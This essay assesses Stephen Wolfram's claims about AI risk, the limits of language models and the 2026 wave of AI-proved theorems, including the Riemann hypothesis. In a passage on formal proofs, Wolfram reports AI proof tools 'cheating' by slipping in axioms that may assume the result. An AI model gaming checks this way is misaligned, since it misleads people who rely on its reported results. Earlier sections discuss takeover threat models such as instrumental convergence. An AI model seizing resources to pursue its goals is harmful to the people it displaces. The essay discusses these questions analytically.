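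But the word can also imply more than steering. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that skill at long projects and want-like behaviour are more or less the same thing. A reply points out that a system good at finding the action that maximises X may do equally well when asked about Y. Such a system steers toward whatever goal its user sets and has none of its own. One could test for the difference by cancelling a task halfway through and seeing whether the system carries on.

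Wolfram isn't alone in his doubts. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, discusses Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The post grants that a crafty AI set on destroying humanity could do it, but disputes the book's case for reasoning about AI as though it had preferences.

Wolfram and Yudkowsky spent much of their debate on detours. *Thoughts after the wolfram and yudkowsky discussion*, a listener's account on LessWrong, describes one in which Wolfram argued that an AI thinking a million times faster than people might not share our idea of space, so its physics could be alien to us and still valid. The listener responded that people could still ask, in terms of their own physics, whether the AI would kill them. That seems right to me, though it leaves open what the AI would do.

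Wolfram took seriously the possibility that quirks of training could give a system goals nobody intended, and he eventually asked what share of all possible goals would be lethal if a powerful system pursued them. According to the listener, Wolfram's intuition came from mollusc shells, which take a huge range of shapes, each with some place in its environment. Yudkowsky thinks most goals would be lethal, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without people who might interfere. This argument is called instrumental convergence.

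Much then depends on how hard the system pursues its goal. An AI that only has to book a flight gains nothing from seizing the world's computers once it has the ticket, whereas one that has to make the booking as certain as possible always has something left to gain. The same listener couldn't see what would make every useful system pursue its goal that hard, and nobody has measured what share of goals would be dangerous. Wolfram ended by asking for firmer calculations, which was a fair request. Another listener reported him saying he "could be convinced".

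### Predicting the winner without the moves

Yudkowsky has had an answer to the argument from unpredictability since at least 2008. Anyone who could predict every move of a much stronger chess player would play just as well, so a weaker player can't foresee all the moves but can still expect to lose. The expected score per game can be calculated from the ratings alone. For a player rated d points higher, it is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), with a draw counting as half a point, so a gap of 800 points gives 0.99.

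People can misjudge the strength of a machine. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the world chess champion Garry Kasparov as its example of the feeling that no mere machine could do what a person does. An interviewer asked him in 1989 about two grandmasters who had recently lost to computers, and eight years later he lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue.

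Wolfram's best reply is that chess is a pocket of reducibility that people built. The board never changes, the rules define winning, and the ratings summarise many earlier games. Programmers also chose the engine's goal, so everyone knows what it is. None of this is true of a new AI acting in the world, and the prediction that "it will win" gives little information about the future if nobody knows what winning would be.

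This reply weakens the case for Yudkowsky's confidence, but it isn't very reassuring. Someone facing a far stronger opponent with unknown aims should still expect to lose whenever their aims conflict, and irreducibility leaves open how often they would conflict.

### Human goals and human work

Wolfram's optimism depends largely on people continuing to choose the goals. On *This Week in Startups* he said that human goals come from biology and history, while an AI has none of its own and could just keep producing words. Automation makes new things possible, and somebody then has to decide which are worth doing. He expected specialised knowledge to lose value and broad thinking and judgment to gain it.

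His historical example was the telephone switchboard. Automatic switching removed the operators' jobs but made a much larger telecommunications industry possible, with many new kinds of work. *Answering the Call of Automation*, a study of American cities by James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross (2024), partly supports him. Later generations of young women were no less likely to have jobs, because other work grew. But a decade on, the operators who had been in the job when the machines arrived were more likely to be in lower-paid work or to have stopped working. The switching machines could also do only one thing, and a system that can learn the new jobs as well might leave less room for people.

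In January 2026 a viewer asked Wolfram how to decide which science to pursue when almost anything becomes possible. "That's a matter of human choice," he said, and compared it to deciding which piece of music to write. He also didn't believe that everybody could stop working and turn everything over to AIs.

However, he had told Fridman that AIs might gain power by making suggestions that people accept, which is a reason to doubt how much human choice will matter. Someone who follows an AI's advice on what to study, whom to hire and how to vote still makes every decision, and the AI hasn't escaped a sandbox. But if nearly everyone accepts nearly every suggestion, the way developers trained the AI will shape the outcome more than anybody's own aims. People could still formally choose the goals without their choice meaning much. It would help to know how often people reject suggestions, and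 whether those who accept them would have wanted the same thing anyway.

### Successors and the singularity

Daniel Faggella, who runs the research firm Emerj, often asks his guests about a "worthy successor" to humanity, an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people should be glad to let it shape the future. His interview with Wolfram came out on 14 February 2026. Its listed subjects include the future of intelligence beyond biological life and the limits of prediction and control (Emerj, 2026).

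The idea of a successor to humanity fits badly with Wolfram's view of intelligence, because it implies a scale on which the successor ranks above people. In the 2024 debate he said that he was long used to computers being smarter than he was, and that he considered the universe smarter too. If intelligence is just sophisticated computation, nature has plenty of it, and humanity was never at the top. But natural systems such as storms don't pursue goals, so living among them is poor preparation for living with an AI that does.

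Wolfram also told Faggella that coarse objectives, which specify only the result, often work better in machine learning than rigid design. This follows from his picture of training as building a wall out of whatever rocks fit. It also strengthens Yudkowsky's case, because such an objective doesn't determine how the system gets there or what else it comes to pursue on the way. Natural selection, for example, favoured people who had more children, but it produced people who invented contraception.

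In the January livestream, a viewer named Ricard asked about the technological singularity, which Wolfram took to mean progress that speeds up until it becomes infinitely fast. "Not gonna happen that way," he answered. He argued that because of irreducibility, there will always be more to discover, and no single discovery could yield all the rest at once. He also doubted that an AI would suddenly improve itself without limit, saying "I just don't believe in that scenario."

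Wolfram is right about infinite speed, but worries about self-improving AI don't depend on it. An AI that did ten years of research in one would transform the world without violating any of the theorems he mentioned. Irreducibility limits how many steps a computation can skip, but not how quickly a machine takes them or how many machines work on different problems at once. In the same session, Wolfram said that nobody had known ChatGPT was possible, let alone that it would arrive in late 2022, which is a good reason not to rule out other sudden jumps.

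After the 2024 debate, one listener estimated a 20% chance that Wolfram would publicly oppose ambitious AI research within eighteen months and a 6% chance that he would become more optimistic. Fourteen months later, Wolfram told viewers that the next things to look forward to included humanoid robots that really work and a way to freeze people and bring them back.

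## Claims about the limits of language models in 2025 and 2026, and what followed

On 31 October 2025, a viewer asked Wolfram what he thought of "the current AI bubble". He replied that people had discovered "a new kind of wild animal" in 2022, the LLM, and now had to work out how to harness it. He uses "harness" to mean the ordinary software, tools and checks built around a model. He said there was "not a lot of evidence" for other people's expectation that LLMs themselves would get much stronger and smarter.

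### The wild animal and its harness

Wolfram listed several methods developers had used to improve LLMs and called them all incremental engineering improvements. Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on a particular kind of task. Chain-of-thought reasoning has the model write out intermediate steps before it answers. A mixture of experts splits the network into parts and runs only a few of them for each token.

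Wolfram expected most of the value to come from harnesses built for particular fields, such as medicine, law and teaching, and from software that lets an LLM act, for example by booking a flight. But he wasn't sure there was a trillion dollars' worth of such work. He also told a medieval story about a man who took a king's money to teach a horse to read and kept asking for more. A cynic might see a parallel with the hope that enough money would produce a machine that does everything people do.

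Wolfram allowed for surprises. Image recognition and fluent text had each arrived suddenly, at a time nobody could have predicted, and he thought humanoid robots might be next, before very long. But he ruled out a breakthrough that would let AI "immediately do all of math and science".

Wolfram's low opinion of reasoning methods was already doubtful when he expressed it, because DeepSeek had reported large gains from reinforcement learning at the start of that year.

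The claim about the model itself became outdated even faster. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, less than four weeks after the stream. *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), starts its account of the year's big jumps in ability with that model. Anthropic had said that tasks nearly impossible for an earlier model a few weeks before were now within reach, and a year later Willison judged that this had held up. Claude Code, the harness in which many programmers used the model, was already nine months old, so most of the jump probably came from the model. But Anthropic could also have improved the harness. Separating the two effects would require testing an old and a new model in both an old and a new harness and comparing all four combinations.

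### Why he expected a ceiling

Wolfram gave two scientific reasons for the limits of LLMs. First, he said that LLMs approximate what people can do off the top of their heads, that neither can run a program that way, and that being clever doesn't help with an irreducible process. Second, he said that a network that computes a lot should be hard to train, because training relies on small changes having predictable effects.

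Both points hold fairly well for a single pass through the network, but a model can also write out its working, or run a program and read the result. Reinforcement learning rewards only the final answer, so training does not require calculating how a small change would have propagated through the program the model ran.

This approach works only if some attempts succeed. A model can learn from one success in a hundred attempts, but not if a billion attempts all fail. Irreducibility can still make a task untrainable by making success that rare, but a task isn't untrainable just because it requires a long computation. Wolfram called weaving computation together with LLMs "an interesting possibility", though he wasn't sure it could be done.

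### Computation-augmented generation

Wolfram's own remedy was to leave the LLM as it is and have an outside system do the computation. Many companies already use retrieval, in which a program searches stored documents for passages related to a question and adds them to the prompt. Computation-augmented generation (CAG) instead adds a result computed for that question.

Suppose someone asks for the water pressure 3,700 metres down in the ocean. Retrieval might find a passage saying that pressure rises by about one atmosphere every ten metres, and the LLM would have to do the rest. A CAG system would recognise a calculation and run it first:

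```
density × gravity × depth = 1,025 × 9.81 × 3,700
                          ≈ 37.2 million pascals
                          ≈ 367 atmospheres
```

The air above the sea adds one more atmosphere. The system puts "368 atmospheres" into the prompt, and the LLM uses that figure in its answer. The method also works for 3,701 metres, even if no stored document mentions that depth.

For larger jobs, Wolfram still advises people to read the code an LLM writes before building on it. He thinks LLMs do very well "at the 80% level" of a precise specification but can't reliably supply the last 20%.

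Wolfram's company sells this remedy through products such as CAG Component APIs, an Agent One API and a Foundation Tool, which connect AI systems to its software. The general argument is sound regardless of who makes it, because calculating a product with a program is more reliable than predicting it with a neural network. But the argument supports tools in general, and a few lines of free Python would handle the ocean example. Showing that Wolfram's tool is the best would require testing the same model on the same questions with his software and with the alternatives. On stream, he cited his company's forty years of consistent design and curated data, which is a reason to run that comparison but doesn't replace it.

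### Two sequences out of a hundred

Later in the October session, a viewer named Zach asked whether Wolfram had seen any new AI-generated mathematics that worked. "Not really," he said, but he described an exception. While writing about lambda calculus, a very small formal system for computation, he had given an LLM 100 sequences of whole numbers and asked for a formula for each. For two of them, it found a formula when his own software and the standard encyclopedia of integer sequences had not. The existing tools could already handle some of the other sequences, so these two cases don't give the LLM's overall success rate. He suspected that the LLM had drawn on a paper containing something similar, but he didn't identify one.

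On 10 April 2026 Wolfram explained his doubts more fully. He said that proofs by human mathematicians tend to be conceptually rich, while computer proofs are technically difficult and contain no new concepts. His example of conceptual richness was the formula for cubic equations, found in the sixteenth century. The equation x³ = 15x + 4 has the solution 4, but finding it with the formula requires taking the square root of −121. To get this ordinary answer, mathematicians had to accept a new kind of number, which turned out to be useful almost everywhere.

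His example of a technical proof was his own. In 2000 he searched through possible axioms for logic and found one that is enough by itself:

```
((a·b)·c)·(a·((a·c)·a)) = c
```

The notation a·b means "not both a and b". Anyone can confirm the equation by trying all eight combinations of true and false. Deriving every other law of logic from it is hard, even a·b = b·a, so Wolfram used an automated theorem prover. Its proof takes about 120 steps, but many of them reuse earlier results, and writing out every reuse in full expands the proof to about 80,000 steps. Wolfram says nobody has ever understood it, and the LLMs he asked to find landmarks in it failed.

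On 15 May Wolfram went further and called this the only interesting new research result that pure automated theorem proving had found. That is wrong even within the same small field, because in 1996 William McCune's program EQP solved the Robbins problem, a question from the 1930s about axioms for Boolean algebra.

In the same session he said that when AIs succeed at a proof, they connect facts from different papers to make a row of "lily pads" that leads to the result.

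### What AI proved in 2026

The biggest results came after that session. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, begin their history of the year with an AI disproof, in May, of a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for eighty years. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge describes a July in which several old conjectures fell, and the mathematician Matt Baker, in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, complained on 10 September that every time he was ready to write about AI, something massive happened. Side by side with Wolfram's statements, the year looks like this:

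| Date | Wolfram | AI mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2025 | Has "not really" seen any that works | |
| 10 April 2026 | Computer proofs bring no new concepts | |
| May 2026 | AIs join up facts from existing papers | Disproof of an 80-year-old Erdős conjecture |
| July 2026 | | Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture |
| By 10 September 2026 | | Fermat's Last Theorem formalised in Lean; Navier-Stokes problem solved |
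| 28 September 2026 | Essay on the future of pure mathematics | |
| October 2026 | | Hundreds of further results from OpenAI |
| 20 November 2026 | | Riemann hypothesis proved |

The Riemann hypothesis (1859) concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It says that every zero of the function has real part ½, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In August, Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that Anthropic's model Claude had made progress on a related problem but couldn't prove the hypothesis itself. Three months later, Claude proved the hypothesis with the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge.

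The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, writes that this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. A group of independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several different checking programs. At the start of 2026, mathematicians had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, reports that two more were solved that year, both with the help of AI.

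"Not really" may have been a fair account of what Wolfram had seen by October 2025, but his forecast was much worse. He said of the big hope of teaching AIs to do mathematics that "we sort of know scientifically that that just can't work". He also claimed some extra credibility, saying he had rarely called something impossible that later proved possible.

Wolfram's prediction that no breakthrough would let AI do all of mathematics still holds if read literally. Proving hundreds of theorems is not proving all of them, and Gödel's work implies that no single consistent system of axioms can settle every question even about whole numbers. But the literal prediction was never at risk of being wrong, and it gave investors and mathematicians no reason to expect so little from AI.

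### Why irreducibility didn't stand in the way

Irreducibility rules out shortcuts in running a program, but a mathematician needs only one proof of a theorem and may find it by any means, including luck. Checking the proof is then mechanical.

Finding a proof can take vastly more work than checking one. If a proof has 120 steps, with ten possible moves at each step, there are 10¹²⁰ sequences to search, but a checker needs to look at only 120 moves to approve the right one. A model that picks the right move 95% of the time will get through all 120 steps about once in 470 attempts. That would be useless to someone who had to judge the attempts by eye, but with a checker to discard the failures, the model becomes an excellent way to find proofs. Real proofs are less tidy, since a valid step can still lead nowhere, but the example shows how an unreliable model and an exact checker can together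 do what neither does alone.

Wolfram knew that for some problems you can guess an answer and then check it, but he didn't expect AI to get nearly as far this way as it did. He described the approach to viewers in October 2025 and said the next version of Wolfram Language would use AI methods in that way.

Checking a counterexample can be easy, as it is for the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture was that any polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant can be undone by another polynomial map. To confirm a counterexample, one multiplies out the determinant and shows that the map sends two different points to the same place. Finding the map was the difficult part, and a commentator quoted by The Algorithmic Bridge thought it "highly unlikely" that the model had done so by brute force.

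A proof can also cover infinitely many cases, which no computation could finish checking. Before 2026, computers had checked more than ten trillion zeros of the zeta function and could have gone on forever without settling the Riemann hypothesis. Wolfram made the same point in April about Fermat's Last Theorem, where trying numbers one by one never rules out a later counterexample. He added that proofs can be arbitrarily long and that their length can't be known beforehand, but admitted that this rarely causes trouble in the mathematics people have chosen to do.

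Wolfram's claims about software are better supported. Ordinary programs don't have the conceptual structure of a mathematical theory, and proving that a program will never fail may take an unlimited amount of work. In May he suspected "quite a cliff" between the programs that people can verify and those they have no hope of verifying. Solving famous problems in mathematics doesn't close that gap.

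### What a checked proof leaves open

In April, Wolfram warned that a formal proof may not prove the intended theorem. He had just asked the latest AI tools to formalise a proof that a very simple machine is universal, meaning that it can run any program. After a long time they produced a proof that the proof checker accepted, but he couldn't tell whether it proved the theorem he had in mind.

A translator has to turn an ordinary program into the machine's starting pattern. If the translator is allowed to do the whole calculation, even a machine that does nothing will appear to be universal. A good definition of universality must forbid that, but the condition is hard to state precisely.

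By May he had found a cruder problem. He said the tools had a "nasty habit of cheating" by adding an axiom that might amount to assuming the result. This is easier to deal with, because Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on.

Neither problem seriously weakens the Riemann proof. The hypothesis fits in one sentence, so to confirm that Lean has checked the right claim, readers need only read that sentence, the definitions behind it, and the list of axioms. Lean checks the 17 million lines in between. Wolfram's warning still applies in full to theorems about universal machines or the safety of a piece of software, where the statement itself may be long and open to argument.

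He also underestimated how much people would come to care about formal proof. In April he described a friend who had solved a problem from the 1600s, evidently Thomas Hales and the Kepler conjecture, and then spent a decade making the proof checkable by computer. "Nobody cared," Wolfram said, because mathematicians believed the result anyway. He likewise saw little point in formalising Fermat's Last Theorem. But mathematicians had other reasons to trust Hales and Andrew Wiles, whereas a computer check may be the only reason to believe an AI proof that runs to millions of lines and that no person has read.

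Wolfram's distinction between technical and conceptual proofs has held up better. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages, and *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) quotes Alpöge calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". This sounds a lot like the logic axiom on a far larger scale, since the result is true and interesting but the proof explains nothing.

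That may not last. Five days after the announcement there was a Lean version of about 76,000 lines, which the mathematician Michael Rubinstein's computer checks also confirmed, so the original length is a poor guide to how complicated the underlying argument is. In Cambridge, the number theorist Jack Thorne gave a talk on the proof to a packed lecture theatre, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Nobody has managed to explain the proof of the logic axiom in 26 years, but hardly anyone apart from Wolfram has had a reason to try, whereas many of the world's best number theorists now have a reason to work on the Riemann proof.

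De Toffoli and Duede would withhold the word "proof" until somebody succeeds, because they think a proof has to be intelligible and give people insight. Wolfram also values insight but still calls his own incomprehensible derivation a proof, and his usage is better. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and they no longer need that assumption, whether or not anyone can explain why the hypothesis is true.

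### Wolfram's reply

Wolfram Research released four more of Wolfram's livestreamed question sessions from June and a keynote in July. Wolfram then responded to the year's headlines in an essay and video on 28 September, about three weeks after the Navier-Stokes news and before OpenAI's October results and the Riemann proof. In *What's the Future for Pure Math Research in the Age of AI?*, Wolfram (2026) admits to getting "a bit impatient" with talk of handing mathematics over to machines. He calls AI "unquestionably useful", above all for searching the literature by theme and connecting results that nobody had put together. He points out that people have read hundreds of papers, while AIs have in effect read millions.

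This is a more generous version of the lily-pad theory, and it may be right about how the proofs come about. But it is no longer a reason to expect little from language models. If connecting known facts can settle problems that no one could solve for a century, then connecting known facts is a much larger part of mathematics than Wolfram suggested when he contrasted it with conceptual work.

He also compares the present to 1988, when people said Mathematica would make mathematics pointless, but it instead raised the level of what mathematicians could do. The comparison makes the present situation look better than it is, because working out integrals was a chore within research, whereas proving open conjectures is how mathematicians have earned jobs and prizes. Baker asks how hiring committees will judge anyone when published results no longer show who had the ability to find them, and what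 the point of research is when machines are better than people "in nearly all respects". Avigad's view in *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* (2026) is closer to Wolfram's. He calls the recent advances "astounding" but thinks that attention to theorem proving hides a broader and more hopeful picture. He grants that the future feels dangerously uncertain to students.

Wolfram's main defence is that great mathematics depends on which questions people ask, and that those questions come from human imagination. He said something similar in October 2025, when a viewer asked which of a top researcher's traits AI would take over last. The results of 2026 are consistent with this, since people had posed the Riemann hypothesis, the Navier-Stokes problem and the Erdős conjecture long before, but they don't test it, because the companies chose problems that were already famous. To test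 it, researchers could mix new conjectures from AI systems with new ones from mathematicians, hide who wrote each one, and check which ones other mathematicians were still working on five years later.
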